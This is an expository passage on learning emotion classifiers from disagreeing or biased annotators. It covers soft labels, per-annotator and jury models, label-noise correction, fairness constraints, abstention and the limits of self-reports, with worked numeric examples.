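The simplest design replaces the single label with a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each option. In an example from *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for speech emotion models, five listeners label a clip. One hears it as neutral, two as angry, two as sad and none as happy, so the soft label is 0.2 neutral, 0.4 angry, 0.4 sad and 0 happy. A consensus label would need a rule to break the tie between angry and sad. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that a model could then look wrong for choosing the other emotion, even though just as many listeners heard it.

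Suppose three of five annotators label a message "anger", two label it "no anger", and the model gives anger a probability of *p*. The penalties under the two kinds of label are

$$\text{majority label: } -\log p \qquad\qquad \text{soft label: } -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The majority penalty keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. The soft penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.23 at *p* = 0.95, so training moves an overconfident model back toward 0.6. Training on the soft label has the same effect as including five copies of the message in the training data, three labelled "anger" and two labelled "no anger".

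Soft labels therefore avoid the problem that a vote can widen the gap between dialects on ambiguous phrases. If annotators label a phrase "anger" 10 percentage points more often in one dialect than in another, a model trained on soft labels learns the same 10-point gap. Converting the model's output to a yes-or-no answer can still widen that gap.

Five votes only roughly show how a larger pool would divide. If 60% of the pool would choose "anger", exactly three of five randomly chosen annotators will choose it only 35% of the time. In training, these sampling errors average out over many similar messages.

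A soft label also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Sampath, Lin and Morency (*SeedBERT*, 2022) had five people judge each of 500 clips from video film reviews. Agreement (kappa) was 0.41 when they picked the main emotion, but 0.71 when they marked every emotion present. A 3-to-2 split between anger and sadness may therefore mean that people heard different emotions, or that all five heard both and had to choose one.

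In speech research, soft labels also let developers keep clips on which no emotion clearly won the vote. Chou trained on recordings of actors and could use 7,774 of them with soft labels, while only 5,531 had a consensus label. Chou's soft labels add 0.75 of a vote to each of four emotions, so a 3-to-2 split becomes shares of 0.47 and 0.34, with 0.09 for each of the other two. Chou also proposed an "all-inclusive rule" that keeps every clip and every rating. Across four English speech databases, models trained this way did better than models trained only on clips with a majority or plurality winner, although having more training clips may explain part of the gain.

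Another of Chou's methods penalises a model for predicting pairs of emotions that annotators rarely chose together. This improved scores on the largest database, but it also builds the annotators' habits into training. If they seldom notice when someone is both relieved and sad, the model will learn to avoid that combination.

Few datasets have released the individual labels that these methods need, as Ohman and Koufakou note.

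### One model with an output for each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a model with a shared part, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small separate output layer for each annotator. A message labelled by annotators A, C and F is used to train the shared part and those three annotators' layers. Given a new message, the model predicts a label for every annotator.

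They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. A vote among the 18 predictions matched the real majority label with an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator took seven times as long and scored 0.535, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

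The results on emotion were less clear. In the GoEmotions data, 82 people labelled Reddit comments, and the new design beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. On average, annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of comments, so someone with 1,000 labels would supply about 16 examples of it. Some annotators had no positive examples of an emotion their output layer was supposed to learn.

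The clearer benefit is a better measure of uncertainty. The spread among the predicted labels matched the disagreement among annotators more closely than standard confidence measures did, on hate speech and on nearly all the emotions. On the Gab posts, the spread averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't, out of a maximum of 0.25. A developer could send messages with a high spread to a person for review. But if every annotator misreads a kind of message in the same way, the predicted labels will agree and nobody will review those messages.

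### Groups of annotators who agree

A model can learn one output for each group of annotators instead of one for each person, which gives each output more data to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering algorithm to sort annotators into three or five groups, based on how well each pair agrees on the items both have labelled. Each group's labels on an item are combined into one, usually by majority vote, and the model is trained on these group labels. A vote among the groups gives the final answer.

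They used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, hate speech and emotion. On the 14 emotion datasets, F1 averaged 0.49 for a shared model with separate output layers and 0.45 for a model trained on majority labels. But in most of the 40, the same few people had labelled every item, so each "group" was one person. Belay and colleagues formed real groups in 15 datasets, five of them on emotion. Averaged over those five, their results are:

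| Design | One output per annotator | One output per group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Shared model, one output layer for all | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Shared model, separate output layers | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The model trained on majority labels averaged 0.50 on the same datasets. Grouping helped a great deal when each annotator had a separate model, but made little difference when annotators already shared one.

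Some of the study's largest gains are probably misleading. On sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, F1 rose from 0.265 with majority labels to 0.663 with groups. About 66% of the posts are neutral, so a classifier that always predicted "neutral" would have an F1 of 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.795 on that label and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.265. The same calculation gives 0.237 for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and 0.475 for English hate speech, close to the majority-label models' scores of 0.235 and 0.474. The majority-label models seem to have learned almost nothing in these cases, so improving on their scores isn't evidence that grouping helps.

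Grouping annotators by overall agreement may also miss the differences that matter. If dialect speakers differ from other annotators only on the 5% of messages in their dialect, the other 95% will largely determine the groups. The algorithm might then separate people who often choose "neutral" from people who rarely do.

### A jury of predicted annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted labels count. Its model learns from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. The developer allots 12 jury seats, for example six to women and six to men. The program draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts how each would rate the text, and averages the 12 ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a decision.

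The jury model was trained on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with about 31 ratings per person. When predicting one person's rating, an ordinary model was off by 0.90 points on average. The error was 0.81 for a version of the jury model whose only information about the person was their groups, and 0.61 for the full version. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the full jury model. When predicting the average rating of ten real annotators, the ordinary model had an error of 0.41 and the jury model 0.27.

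When online moderators chose their own juries, about 14% of decisions changed. Two random annotators disagreed on 46% of the affected comments, compared with 37% of the rest. Gordon and colleagues say that taking the median protects against wrong predictions about a few jurors, but less well against errors that affect most of them.

### The shared task on disagreement

A shared task is a contest in which research teams work on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on one for models that learn from disagreement, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. None of its four datasets covers emotion, though sarcasm and irony come close. Teams could predict the soft label of each item, the labels of individual annotators, or both. These are the average errors on individual annotators, where 0 is perfect:

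| Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Always choosing the most common label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

On irony, only the winning system did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators caused this, but that can't be the only cause, because the sarcasm data has more annotators and fewer labels from each, yet the best system improved on the baseline by a third. The large gains in the last two rows need some caution, because the best systems there could use the annotators' written explanations, which may reveal the label.

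In predicting soft labels for irony (the share of annotators who chose each label), the best system differed from the annotators' votes by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. Most items had about five votes. If 60% of a pool of annotators would choose one label, a model that predicted exactly 60% would still differ from the votes of five random members by about 0.33 on average. The best system may therefore be closer to the lowest achievable error than its score suggests.

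Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator's labels. Its organisers still consider it an open question whether modelling individuals or groups is useful, as they did in their report on the previous contest, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023).

### Past labels and demographics

A language model that received examples of an annotator's earlier labels in its prompt won the 2025 contest overall. These examples produced large gains, while the annotator's demographic details had a negligible effect. But a smaller model from another team improved when it learned from annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

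Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues (2021), in *Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions*, compared the two kinds of information directly. In their data, 8,853 people in Poland had rated the emotions that online reviews evoked, with about 50 people per review. From a person's past ratings, the researchers calculated how far that person usually departs from everyone else:

$$\text{PEB}(u,c) = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{d \in D_u} \frac{v_{c,d,u} - \mu_{c,d}}{\sigma_{c,d}}$$

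*v* is person *u*'s rating of emotion *c* for review *d*, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of other people's ratings of that emotion for that review, and *D_u* is the set of reviews the person has rated. A positive score means the person tends to give higher ratings than others.

They then predicted the ratings of people the model had not trained on. F1 was 0.18 with the text alone, 0.22 with the text and demographics, and 0.38 with the text and the personal score. Demographics improved F1 only a fifth as much as past ratings did, and adding demographics to the personal score made no significant difference. Five to seven past ratings gave most of the benefit, so sparse data is less of a problem for a simple score than for an output layer.

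But the personal score reached 0.32 without any text, so a general habit, such as using the high end of every scale, must account for much of it. Knowing that habit doesn't help predict whether someone will recognise a particular phrase as a joke.

A model that uses demographics in place of individuals can also stereotype annotators. If 60% of a group's members read a phrase as a joke and 40% read it as anger, a model with one answer per group will predict "joke" for all of them, which repeats the majority vote inside the group. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly to avoid this, but a model with only 31 ratings from someone still has to rely on ratings from similar people, and may rely on them too much. They also warn that attackers could recover private details about annotators, such as their sexual orientation.

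### Errors that remain

In Troiano and colleagues' data, sometimes only one or two of the five readers chose the writer's emotion. A soft label records those choices as 20% or 40%, while a vote would discard most of them. But when no reader chose the writer's emotion, the soft label gives it 0%, and no jury of those five readers would choose it.

The makeup of the annotator pool matters for the same reason. If 20% of the annotators are dialect speakers who recognise a phrase as a joke, a soft label records their reading, and a developer can give them a majority on a jury. But if the developer recruited none and everyone else reads the phrase as anger, all these designs will predict anger with high confidence.

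Sampath and colleagues try to recover the range of annotators' readings from consensus labels alone by training several copies of a network that differ only in their random starting values. Accuracy on emotions rose from 20% to 31%. But random starting values contain no information about how a dialect speaker would read a message, so the method can't recover a reading that is missing from the labels.

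Tests of these methods rarely expose such errors. Mostafazadeh Davani et al. and Belay et al. score their final predictions against majority labels, and the shared task scores systems against labels from the same annotators they trained on. A model that copied every annotator's bias exactly would get a perfect score for predicting individual annotators' labels.

The output is also easy to misread. If a well-trained model returns 0.6 for anger, it estimates that 60% of annotators would label the text as angry, but a manager who sees "anger: 60%" will probably take it as the chance that the writer was angry.

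### Who decides which output counts

The developer still has to turn the predicted labels into a decision. Taking a majority vote discards the minority reading, just later in the process. However, the developer can change the rule without retraining the model, for instance by lowering the number of votes needed to alert a crisis counsellor.

A jury's decision depends on who chooses the jurors. The annotators in the toxicity data were 74% white, and the moderators chose juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white people found among those annotators. Most moderators said they wanted diversity, or wanted to include the people targeted by the comments. Another developer could exclude those people or choose racist jurors. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries, and warn that a platform could use a jury to evade blame for its own decisions.

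The right jury for an emotion classifier depends on the question. If a tool warns people about how colleagues will read an email, the jurors should resemble those colleagues. To judge whether the warehouse worker was angry, jurors from the worker's own team would probably do better than strangers, though the model still wouldn't have the joke as context.

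## Correcting labels and models against an outside measure

A developer cannot determine from the votes alone whether the regional writers in the dialect example are angrier or the annotators misread some of the calm ones. To remove the bias, the developer has to add information, such as self-reports from some of the writers, or assume something, for example that both dialect groups are equally angry.

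Some methods repair labels using only the dataset, for instance by replacing each label with the one that most of a set of models predict. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested six such methods in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. They added errors that favoured one group to labels they assumed were correct, repaired the labels, and trained models on the result. The method that reduced discrimination most relabels items to match others in the same cluster, but it also lowered predictive performance. Such methods assume that most labels on similar items are right. If annotators mislabel nearly every calm message containing a certain blunt phrase as "anger", the few correct labels will look like mistakes, and the repair may change them to "anger" too.

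### Working backwards from known error rates

In the dialect example, annotators label 20% of calm regional messages as angry (*a*) and miss 10% of the angry ones (*b*). A developer could estimate these rates by collecting self-reports for a sample of regional messages. If *p* is the share of all messages labelled "anger", solving the noise formula for the true share of angry messages, θ (theta), gives

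$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b} = \frac{0.34 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20 - 0.10} = 20\%$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models that grade answers. For the standard dialect, the estimator gives (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is also 20%, so the 12-point gap between the dialects disappears.

The correction is only as good as the estimated error rates:

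| Estimate used for regional messages | Calm messages labelled "anger" | Angry messages missed | Corrected rate of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rates | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| False-anger rate too low | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| False-anger rate too high | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| Missed-anger rate too high | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Rates from the standard dialect | 5% | 10% | 34% |

A small error in the false-anger rate matters about four times as much as an equal error in the missed-anger rate, because there are four calm messages for every angry one. The mistake in the last row is probably the easiest to make. A developer who collects self-reports mainly from standard-dialect writers and applies the resulting rates to everyone leaves the whole regional bias in place.

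Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty. By that formula, self-reports for 200 random regional messages would put the true rate at 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,300 self-reports. Lee and colleagues use human judgements as the truth and correct a language model's labels towards them. If a developer did that with the annotators' labels on regional messages, the "corrected" rate would be 34% rather than 20%.

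Which writers the developer asks also matters. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, explains that the way researchers draw a validation sample determines which error rates they can estimate. A developer who asked only the writers of messages labelled "anger" would learn that 16 in every 34 had been calm, but not how many angry writers the annotators had missed.

Even a well-drawn sample supports a correction only for messages that annotators read in the same way as the sampled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Only the larger set included pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper calls the transfer of error rates "a plausible but untested assumption". Similarly, people who agree to report their emotions may write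 more openly than those who refuse, which would make their emotions easier to read.

The correction fails when labels contain little information about the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable as the denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*, approaches zero. If annotators chose "anger" for 45% of calm messages and 55% of angry ones, the denominator would be 0.10, and a one-point error in *p* would move the corrected rate by ten points.

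Labels of perceived emotion may sometimes be so uninformative about felt emotion that no formula can recover one from the other. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested models trained on observers' labels against people's own reports, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored about 0 on arousal and 0.3 on valence, though valence reached 0.6 to 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker.

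When an emotion is rare, a small error in estimating how often annotators wrongly apply its label can badly distort the corrected rate, even if the annotators are fairly accurate. Suppose 1% of messages express fear, and annotators catch 80% of them but also label 3% of the other messages "fear". They then label 3.8% of all messages "fear". If the developer estimates the false-positive rate at 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate of fear is 2.3%, more than twice the true rate. If the estimate is 4%, the corrected rate is negative.

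### From a corrected rate to a corrected model

A developer who knows that 20% of regional writers are angry can't tell from that which "anger" labels are wrong, but can still correct a model trained on those labels. The simplest way is to move the cut-off to the learned probability that corresponds to a true probability of one half. By the noise formula, this is 0.55 for regional messages and 0.475 for standard ones.

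Another way is to change the training penalty so that the annotators' errors cancel out on average. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang and colleagues adapt an existing method for this to error rates that differ between groups. If ℓ_A is the ordinary penalty for a message labelled "anger" and ℓ_C the one for a message labelled "no anger", the new penalties are

$$\text{"anger": } \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_A - b\,\ell_C}{1-a-b} \qquad\qquad \text{"no anger": } \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_C - a\,\ell_A}{1-a-b}$$

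With the regional error rates, the new penalty is 1.14ℓ_A − 0.14ℓ_C for the label "anger" and 1.29ℓ_C − 0.29ℓ_A for "no anger". A calm regional message is labeled "anger" 20% of the time and "no anger" 80% of the time. Averaging the new penalties in those proportions gives exactly ℓ_C, the penalty the model would get with correct labels.

Both methods assume that annotators are equally likely to misread any calm message from the same group. That assumption fails for a blunt phrase that annotators misread as angry 60% of the time. If nobody who uses the phrase is angry, the correction only lowers the model's probability of anger from 0.6 to (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 0.57, so the model still predicts "anger" for every such message. To fix this, the developer would first have to suspect that annotators misread the phrase, and would then need self-reports for messages that contain it.

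### Tying a model to facial movements

Photographs from the web rarely come with self-reports, so Chen and Joo used facial action units as their outside measure. They added a penalty that encourages a network to treat two faces alike if they make the same movements. They wanted to avoid changing the labels themselves, which they say may have legal implications as a form of training on falsified data.

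The penalty compares three faces at a time. Faces *i* and *j* have the same action units, such as a smiling man and a smiling woman, and face *k* has different ones, such as an unsmiling man. The network turns each face *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), and the penalty is

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\ \|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|^2 - \|f(x_i) - f(x_k)\|^2 + \alpha\big)$$

where the double bars measure the distance between two lists and α is a margin. Suppose α is 0.5, the squared distance between the two smiling faces is 0.9, and the squared distance between the two men is 0.4. The network has grouped the faces more by gender than by smile, and the penalty is 1.0. Training then moves the smiling faces together and the two men apart, until the penalty reaches zero.

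The full training objective is the ordinary label penalty plus λ (lambda) times this penalty. A larger λ lets the network depart further from the labels. Once the network represents a smiling man and a smiling woman with nearly the same list of numbers, it has little basis for calling only the woman happy.

Chen and Joo compared their method with four existing ones, on test photographs in which men and women were happy equally often. The figures are the share of women classified as happy minus the share of men, averaged over five training runs:

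| Method | ResNet-50, 20,000 training images | MobileNetV2, 8,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| Uniform confusion | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| Gradient projection | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| Domain discriminative | 0.076 | 0.064 |
| Domain independent | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| Chen and Joo's method | 0.006 | 0.028 |

On the larger network, their method removed about 90% of the gap. Domain discriminative training, which teaches the network to recognise gender along with emotion, widened the gap there, but the increase was small compared with the variation between runs. On the smaller network, domain discriminative training slightly reduced the gap.

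The method also inherits the smile detector's errors. If women in the training photographs smile more, the method will remove a small real difference along with the bias. The gap of 0.006 on balanced photographs does not suggest that it overcorrected.

Tying a network to action units would probably work less well for other emotions. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports that action units explained 73% of the variation in how well happiness was recognised, but only 38% for fear, so they would give the network much less information for judging fear.

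### Requiring equal rates

A developer without an outside measure can assume that the groups have equal rates of an emotion and adjust the labels to match. Singer and colleagues' FairCrowd algorithm does this for any method of combining votes. It starts with the estimated probability that each item's label should be positive, which for majority voting is the share of annotators who voted positive. The developer sets the largest acceptable gap between the groups' rates of positive labels. The algorithm then raises the cut-off for a positive label in the group with the higher rate and lowers it in the other group, by the smallest amount that brings the gap within the limit.

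With equal numbers of messages in each dialect, the cut-offs might be 0.6 for regional messages and 0.4 for standard ones. A regional message with four votes out of five for "anger" keeps that label, and one with two votes doesn't get it. Regional messages with exactly three votes and standard ones with exactly two are on the cut-off, so the algorithm labels a random share of them "anger", choosing the share that produces the required gap.

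Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on simulated votes, predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and ratings of toxic comments and hate speech. At the same gap, its labels were usually more accurate than those of an earlier method that flips labels without using the probabilities, though the two were about equal on hate speech. Another method hadn't finished after 30 hours on the two larger datasets, while FairCrowd took less than two seconds. Reducing the gap usually made the labels match the reference labels less closely, though it made almost no difference for majority votes about defendants.

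If the groups really differ, making their rates equal creates errors. Suppose 34 of 100 regional writers and 20 of 100 standard-dialect writers are angry, and annotators label all 200 messages correctly. To remove the gap, the algorithm must mislabel at least 14 messages.

Even when the groups are equally angry, the algorithm may change the wrong labels. Suppose 20 writers in each group are angry, and all five annotators also misread the same 14 calm regional messages as angry. The 34 regional messages labelled "anger" then have identical votes, so the algorithm has to change 14 of those labels at random. On average, about eight of the 14 belong to writers who really were angry. The two groups now have equal rates of "anger" labels, but the number of wrong labels has risen from 14 to about 16.

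### When a fairness rule does harm

Developers can also require a model to be equally accurate for each group, but if they measure accuracy against biased labels, the rule can make the model worse. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on a standard dataset about adults' incomes. They flipped 30% of the women's training labels at random and left the men's alone. They then trained one model normally and another to find the same share of positive cases among women as among men:

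| Measured on correct labels | Women, normal model | Women, equal-rate model | Men, normal model | Men, equal-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Negative cases wrongly called positive | 53% | 78% | 47% | 84% |

Accuracy fell more for men than for women, even though errors had been added only to the women's labels. Many of the women labelled positive were really negative, so an accurate model would appear to find a smaller share of the positives among women than among men. The easiest way to make the two rates equal was to classify nearly everyone as positive.

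The rule works better if the developer also corrects for the label errors. In another test on the same data, Wang and colleagues gave men's and women's labels different error rates. Training with an equal-error rule on the uncorrected labels left a gap of 8.4 percentage points between the groups and an accuracy of 76%. When they used the true error rates to correct both the training penalty and the rule, the gap was 1.5 points and accuracy was 81%. When they estimated the error rates from the flawed labels instead, the gap stayed small but accuracy was only 76%. But on a dataset of only 1,000 loan applicants, the correction widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.8.

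### Abstaining, or not inferring at all

A developer who can't remove a bias can limit what the classifier outputs. One way is to describe the output accurately, for example as "about 60% of readers would call this angry" instead of "anger: 60%". Another is to let the classifier abstain when its confidence is low.

Letting a model abstain usually raises its average accuracy but can widen the differences between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets, none about emotion. In one, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Abstaining on half the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the model abstained more.

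Abstaining on low-confidence messages can lower a model's accuracy on a group when the model is confidently wrong about that group, as it will be if annotators consistently misread the group's messages. Suppose a classifier is right about 60 of 100 regional messages and wrong about 40. It has low confidence in 30 of its right answers but only 10 of its wrong ones. If it abstains on the 40 low-confidence messages, it is right about 30 of the remaining 60, and accuracy drops from 60% to 50%.

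Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when the model had been trained to be about equally accurate for all of them. But a developer with biased labels can't easily check whether a model is equally accurate across groups. Models also tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so abstention affects those groups more. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people must then decide the abstained cases unaided. If they read the regional dialect the way the annotators did, their decisions will have the same bias the classifier's would have had.

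Developers can most reliably avoid biased inferences about emotion by not inferring emotion at all. Software could show a manager that complaints about workload have doubled without labeling anyone's emotions, or ask a warehouse worker how things are going. This approach rules out some uses, such as detecting distress in people who wouldn't answer. For those uses, developers still have to weigh the harm of missing a case against the harm of a false alarm.

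### What self-reports and muscle movements can establish

Corrections based on self-reports inherit any errors in those reports. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* describes Robinson and Clore's theory of how people answer questions about their emotions. People report the current feeling if they still have it. If not, they rely on memories of the event, then on beliefs about how such events usually feel, and finally on beliefs about themselves, including gender stereotypes. If a woman reports sadness about last month partly because she believes women are sadder, her report may contain the same stereotype as the annotators' labels. The labels would then match her report, so the correction would not remove the bias.

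Asking people how they feel in the moment reduces this problem. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* cites findings that people looking back overestimate both their positive and negative feelings, compared with what they reported at the time. But it warns that rating emotions repeatedly can change how people answer.

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people wrote to a customer-service chatbot that was secretly operated by humans, then labelled their own messages from one conversation. Three annotators labelled the same 838 messages. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 among the annotators, but averaged only 0.21 between each annotator and the writers.

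In 91% of the cases where the writer or the annotator marked desire, only the annotator did. Annotators may have relied on words like "want", but few customers would call wanting a refund an emotion. For fear and relief, more than 70% of the labels came from the writer alone, and annotators often read relief as gratitude. The mismatch on desire looks more like a disagreement about what the word means, while the mismatch on fear looks more like a feeling that didn't show in the text. The alpha of 0.21 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mismatch.

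People may also feel an emotion and choose not to show it. *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions* reports that, in a study of reactions to sexism, both men and women said they had felt more anger and sadness than they expressed, and the gap was larger for women. A developer will therefore get different answers by asking "What did your message express?" than by asking "What did you feel?", and the difference will vary by group. If people also hide the emotion from the developer, neither question will reveal it.

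Muscle movements don't depend on memory or candour, but they are a weaker guide than self-reports to what a person feels. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, people watched films chosen to cause surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness, and rated their emotions. The ratings significantly predicted only three of the 20 facial movements observed, and raising the lip corners was not one of them. No film had more than 29 viewers, so the study could have missed weaker links between emotions and movements.

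*The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, found that researchers infer emotions inconsistently from coded facial movements, called action units. Action units are therefore a good way to check whether annotators treat the same smile differently on men and women, but they don't reliably show whether either person was happy.

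### Checking thoughts and reasoning

A self-report can't settle whether a thought is distorted, because someone with a distorted thought usually believes it. For predictions, the closest thing to an outside measure is to wait and see what happens. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes a form on which clients write down a worry and then the feared outcome as a film director would stage it, so that it is specific enough to check. After the event, they rate whether it went better or worse than expected.

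*Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020) used a similar record with 29 people in treatment for generalised anxiety disorder. They noted their worries for 10 days and tracked the outcomes over 30 days, and independent raters coded the results. Of the worries that included a prediction, 91.4% did not come true.

The 91.4% of worries that didn't come true weren't necessarily all distorted. Someone who correctly thinks a lump has a 5% chance of being cancer will usually turn out not to have cancer. The participants also gave their worries a much higher chance of coming true than the outcomes justified, which is stronger evidence of distortion. This comparison needs many predictions from the same person or group. If a man who had lost nine of twelve flats expected another refusal, a single landlord offering him a viewing wouldn't show that he was wrong to expect it.

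With enough such records, a developer could estimate, separately for different groups, how often annotators mislabel well-founded predictions as fortune telling, and correct for it. Other distortions are harder to check. Overgeneralisation can sometimes be checked by counting, for example, how many colleagues helped the warehouse worker last month. Checking for mind reading would require asking the other person, who may not answer honestly. Whether a thought is a "fallacy of fairness" depends on what one thinks people owe each other, which no measurement can settle.

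Ratings of reasoning can also be only partly checked against an outside measure. A developer can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether the town has no other early bus, but how well a reason supports a conclusion is usually a matter of judgement.

For most cognition labels, a developer can't estimate the error rates that a correction requires. They can still collect more facts before labelling, for instance by asking writers what their belief is based on. They can also limit the output to what the labels can support, such as "Trained readers would call this overgeneralisation". A therapist who sees that can ask the patient whether anybody does help.
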